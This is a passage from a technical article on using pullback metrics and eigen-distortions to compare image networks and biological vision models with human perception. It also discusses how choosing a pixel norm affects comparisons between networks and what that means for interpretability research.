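People saw an original photograph and a distorted version for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. A person's threshold was the distortion amplitude at which they were right 75% of the time. For each model, Berardino and colleagues divided the threshold for the predicted least noticeable change by the threshold for the predicted most noticeable one, and averaged the logarithm of this ratio over six photographs and all observers. A model that shares human sensitivities should produce a large ratio.

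Ten people took part in the test of VGG16, a network trained to recognize objects. Its early layers predicted human sensitivity better than its later ones. Later layers were generally better at predicting which changes people would notice most easily, but people also found it easier to see the changes that these layers predicted would be hard to see. The later layers were therefore insensitive to some changes that people notice.

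A second test, with 19 people, compared models fitted to human ratings of distorted images. Four of the models simulated the lateral geniculate nucleus, an early stage of human vision. The most complete of these had 12 parameters, compared with 436,908 in a general-purpose convolutional network.

On ratings not used to fit the models, the convolutional network did best, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the most complete biological model. The eigen-distortions ranked the models differently. The three biological models with gain control, which adjusts responses to the local brightness or contrast, did significantly better than the convolutional network and a version of VGG16 fitted to the same ratings. They also did better than every layer of the original VGG16, although one of the three had a correlation of only 0.74 with the ratings. The ratings covered a fixed set of distortions,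 whereas the eigen-distortions tested each model on its own most extreme predictions.

#### What the thresholds say about the two metrics

The detection thresholds test the pullback metric, which combines the model with its assumed noise. If people first notice the change ε₁ at amplitude a and the change ε₂ at amplitude b, then J(aε₁) and J(bε₂) should have the same length in a correct model. This comparison depends on the output metric but not on how length is measured in pixel space.

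The choice of pixel norm still affects which image changes the experiment tests and the size of the ratio used to rank the models. If the norm gave less weight to fine detail than to broad changes in brightness, the eigen-distortions would be different, and imperfect models might rank differently. A model whose pullback metric matched the human one up to a constant would get the highest possible score under any pixel norm. So although the experiment can reveal a poor model of vision, it cannot show that Euclidean pixel length is the right input metric.

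### Comparing networks without a pixel norm

Comparing two networks directly removes the pixel norm from the choice of changes. Let F_A and F_B be the pullback metrics of networks A and B at the same image, and look for the change u that A is most sensitive to relative to B:

maximize (u^T F_A u)/(u^T F_B u).

This is the problem that defines the first singular vector of A, with F_B as the input metric, so the solution satisfies

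F_A u = λ F_B u,

where λ is the value of the ratio. The solution with the largest λ is the change that A notices most relative to B, and the one with the smallest λ is the change that B notices most relative to A. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, credit this method to Zhou and colleagues.

The ratio of the two networks' sensitivities in a direction u does not depend on the pixel norm. For any inner product G on pixels, the squared sensitivities per unit of length are (u^T F_A u)/(u^T G u) and (u^T F_B u)/(u^T G u), so G cancels when one is divided by the other.

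Of the two small networks compared earlier, the first has a Jacobian with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the second has a Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). For this pair, the two changes are (0.36, −0.93) and (0.93, −0.36). If we multiply the first input by 10, they become (3.6, −0.93) and (9.3, −0.36), which are the same changes in the new units.

Feather and colleagues extend the comparison to any number of networks. If d_n(u) is the length of network n's response to u, they look for two changes, ε₁ and ε₂, for which

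log(d_n(ε₁)/d_n(ε₂))

varies as much as possible between networks. They call these changes principal distortions. Doubling the length of ε₁ adds log 2 to the value for every network, so it does not affect the variance. With two networks, the solutions are the two changes found above.

#### Null directions bring the pixel norm back

This argument assumes that each network responds at least a little to every change, which many layers cannot do. The last ResNet50 layer that Feather and colleagues test has 2,048 outputs, but a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so many changes to the image have no first-order effect on that layer. If another layer does respond to one of these changes, the logarithm is infinite for one layer and finite for the other, so the variance has no maximum.

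Feather and colleagues note that null directions can cause problems in principle, but report none in their experiments. If problems arise, they suggest adding a small multiple of the identity to each pullback metric, which would make the maximized quantity depend on the pixel norm. Without this addition the quantity does not depend on that norm, but the search for its maximum does. The program stops after a fixed number of steps, usually 2,500, and each step follows the gradient with respect to the pixels, which uses the dot product to convert sensitivities into a displacement. When some layers have null directions, the pixel norm may therefore affect the result through the path of the search. Repeating the search with rescaled pixels would show how large this effect is.

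#### Results for image networks

Across 100 photographs, the principal distortions consistently separated the layers of AlexNet from those of ResNet50, another image classifier. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured or high-contrast areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. Feather and colleagues found the same difference when they trained three copies of each network from different random starting weights, and when they included versions trained to rely less on texture. When they instead included versions trained to resist adversarial examples (small changes designed to fool a network), the distortions separated the networks by training method rather than by architecture.

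Multiplying all of a layer's responses by a constant does not change these results, because the constant cancels in the ratio. The relative scales of the layer's units can still affect them, because each layer's output metric is the dot product on its activations. Cain's rewrites stretch some directions in a hidden layer more than others without changing the network's predictions, so they could change the principal distortions.

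Feather and colleagues judged the distortions by eye and did not measure human thresholds. For each of the four biological models, they scaled the two distortions so that the model was equally sensitive to both, then looked at whether both were visible. The most complete model and the simplest one, which has no gain control, seemed closest to human vision. The good result for the simplest model conflicts with Berardino and colleagues' experiment, in which models with more of the biological components did better. Inspection by eye is weaker evidence than measured thresholds, but the disagreement also shows that a model's ranking can depend on which distortions the test uses. Feather and colleagues describe an experiment that could settle this by having observers compare the two distortions at various strengths until they looked equally strong.

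### Why interpretability often lacks such a check

Forecasters can in principle test both metrics. They can base the input metric on the errors of the analysis and the output metric on which forecast errors matter to the user, then use later observations to check whether the predicted errors occurred. Vision researchers can test the pullback metric by asking people whether they notice a change.

An interpretability researcher who perturbs a hidden layer usually has no comparable evidence about the size of the perturbation. The activation has no error covariance, because it does not estimate a true value that could be observed later, and people cannot perceive it directly. The output is easier to check. Wang and Ponce, for instance, asked people whether they could see the changes that singular vectors made to generated images. But such answers only describe the effects of the perturbations,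 not which perturbations of the hidden layer should count as equally large.

Activations contain measurable errors in some situations. When engineers run a language model with 4-bit numbers to save memory, rounding changes its activations slightly. They could measure the covariance of these rounding errors, use its inverse as the input metric, and choose an output metric such as the Fisher metric on the model's predictions. They could then use the leading singular vectors to predict which rounding errors do the most damage, and test the prediction by running the model at both levels of precision. The results would apply only to rounding. A different question about the same layer, such as which direction best represents a concept, would need a separate reason for choosing a metric.
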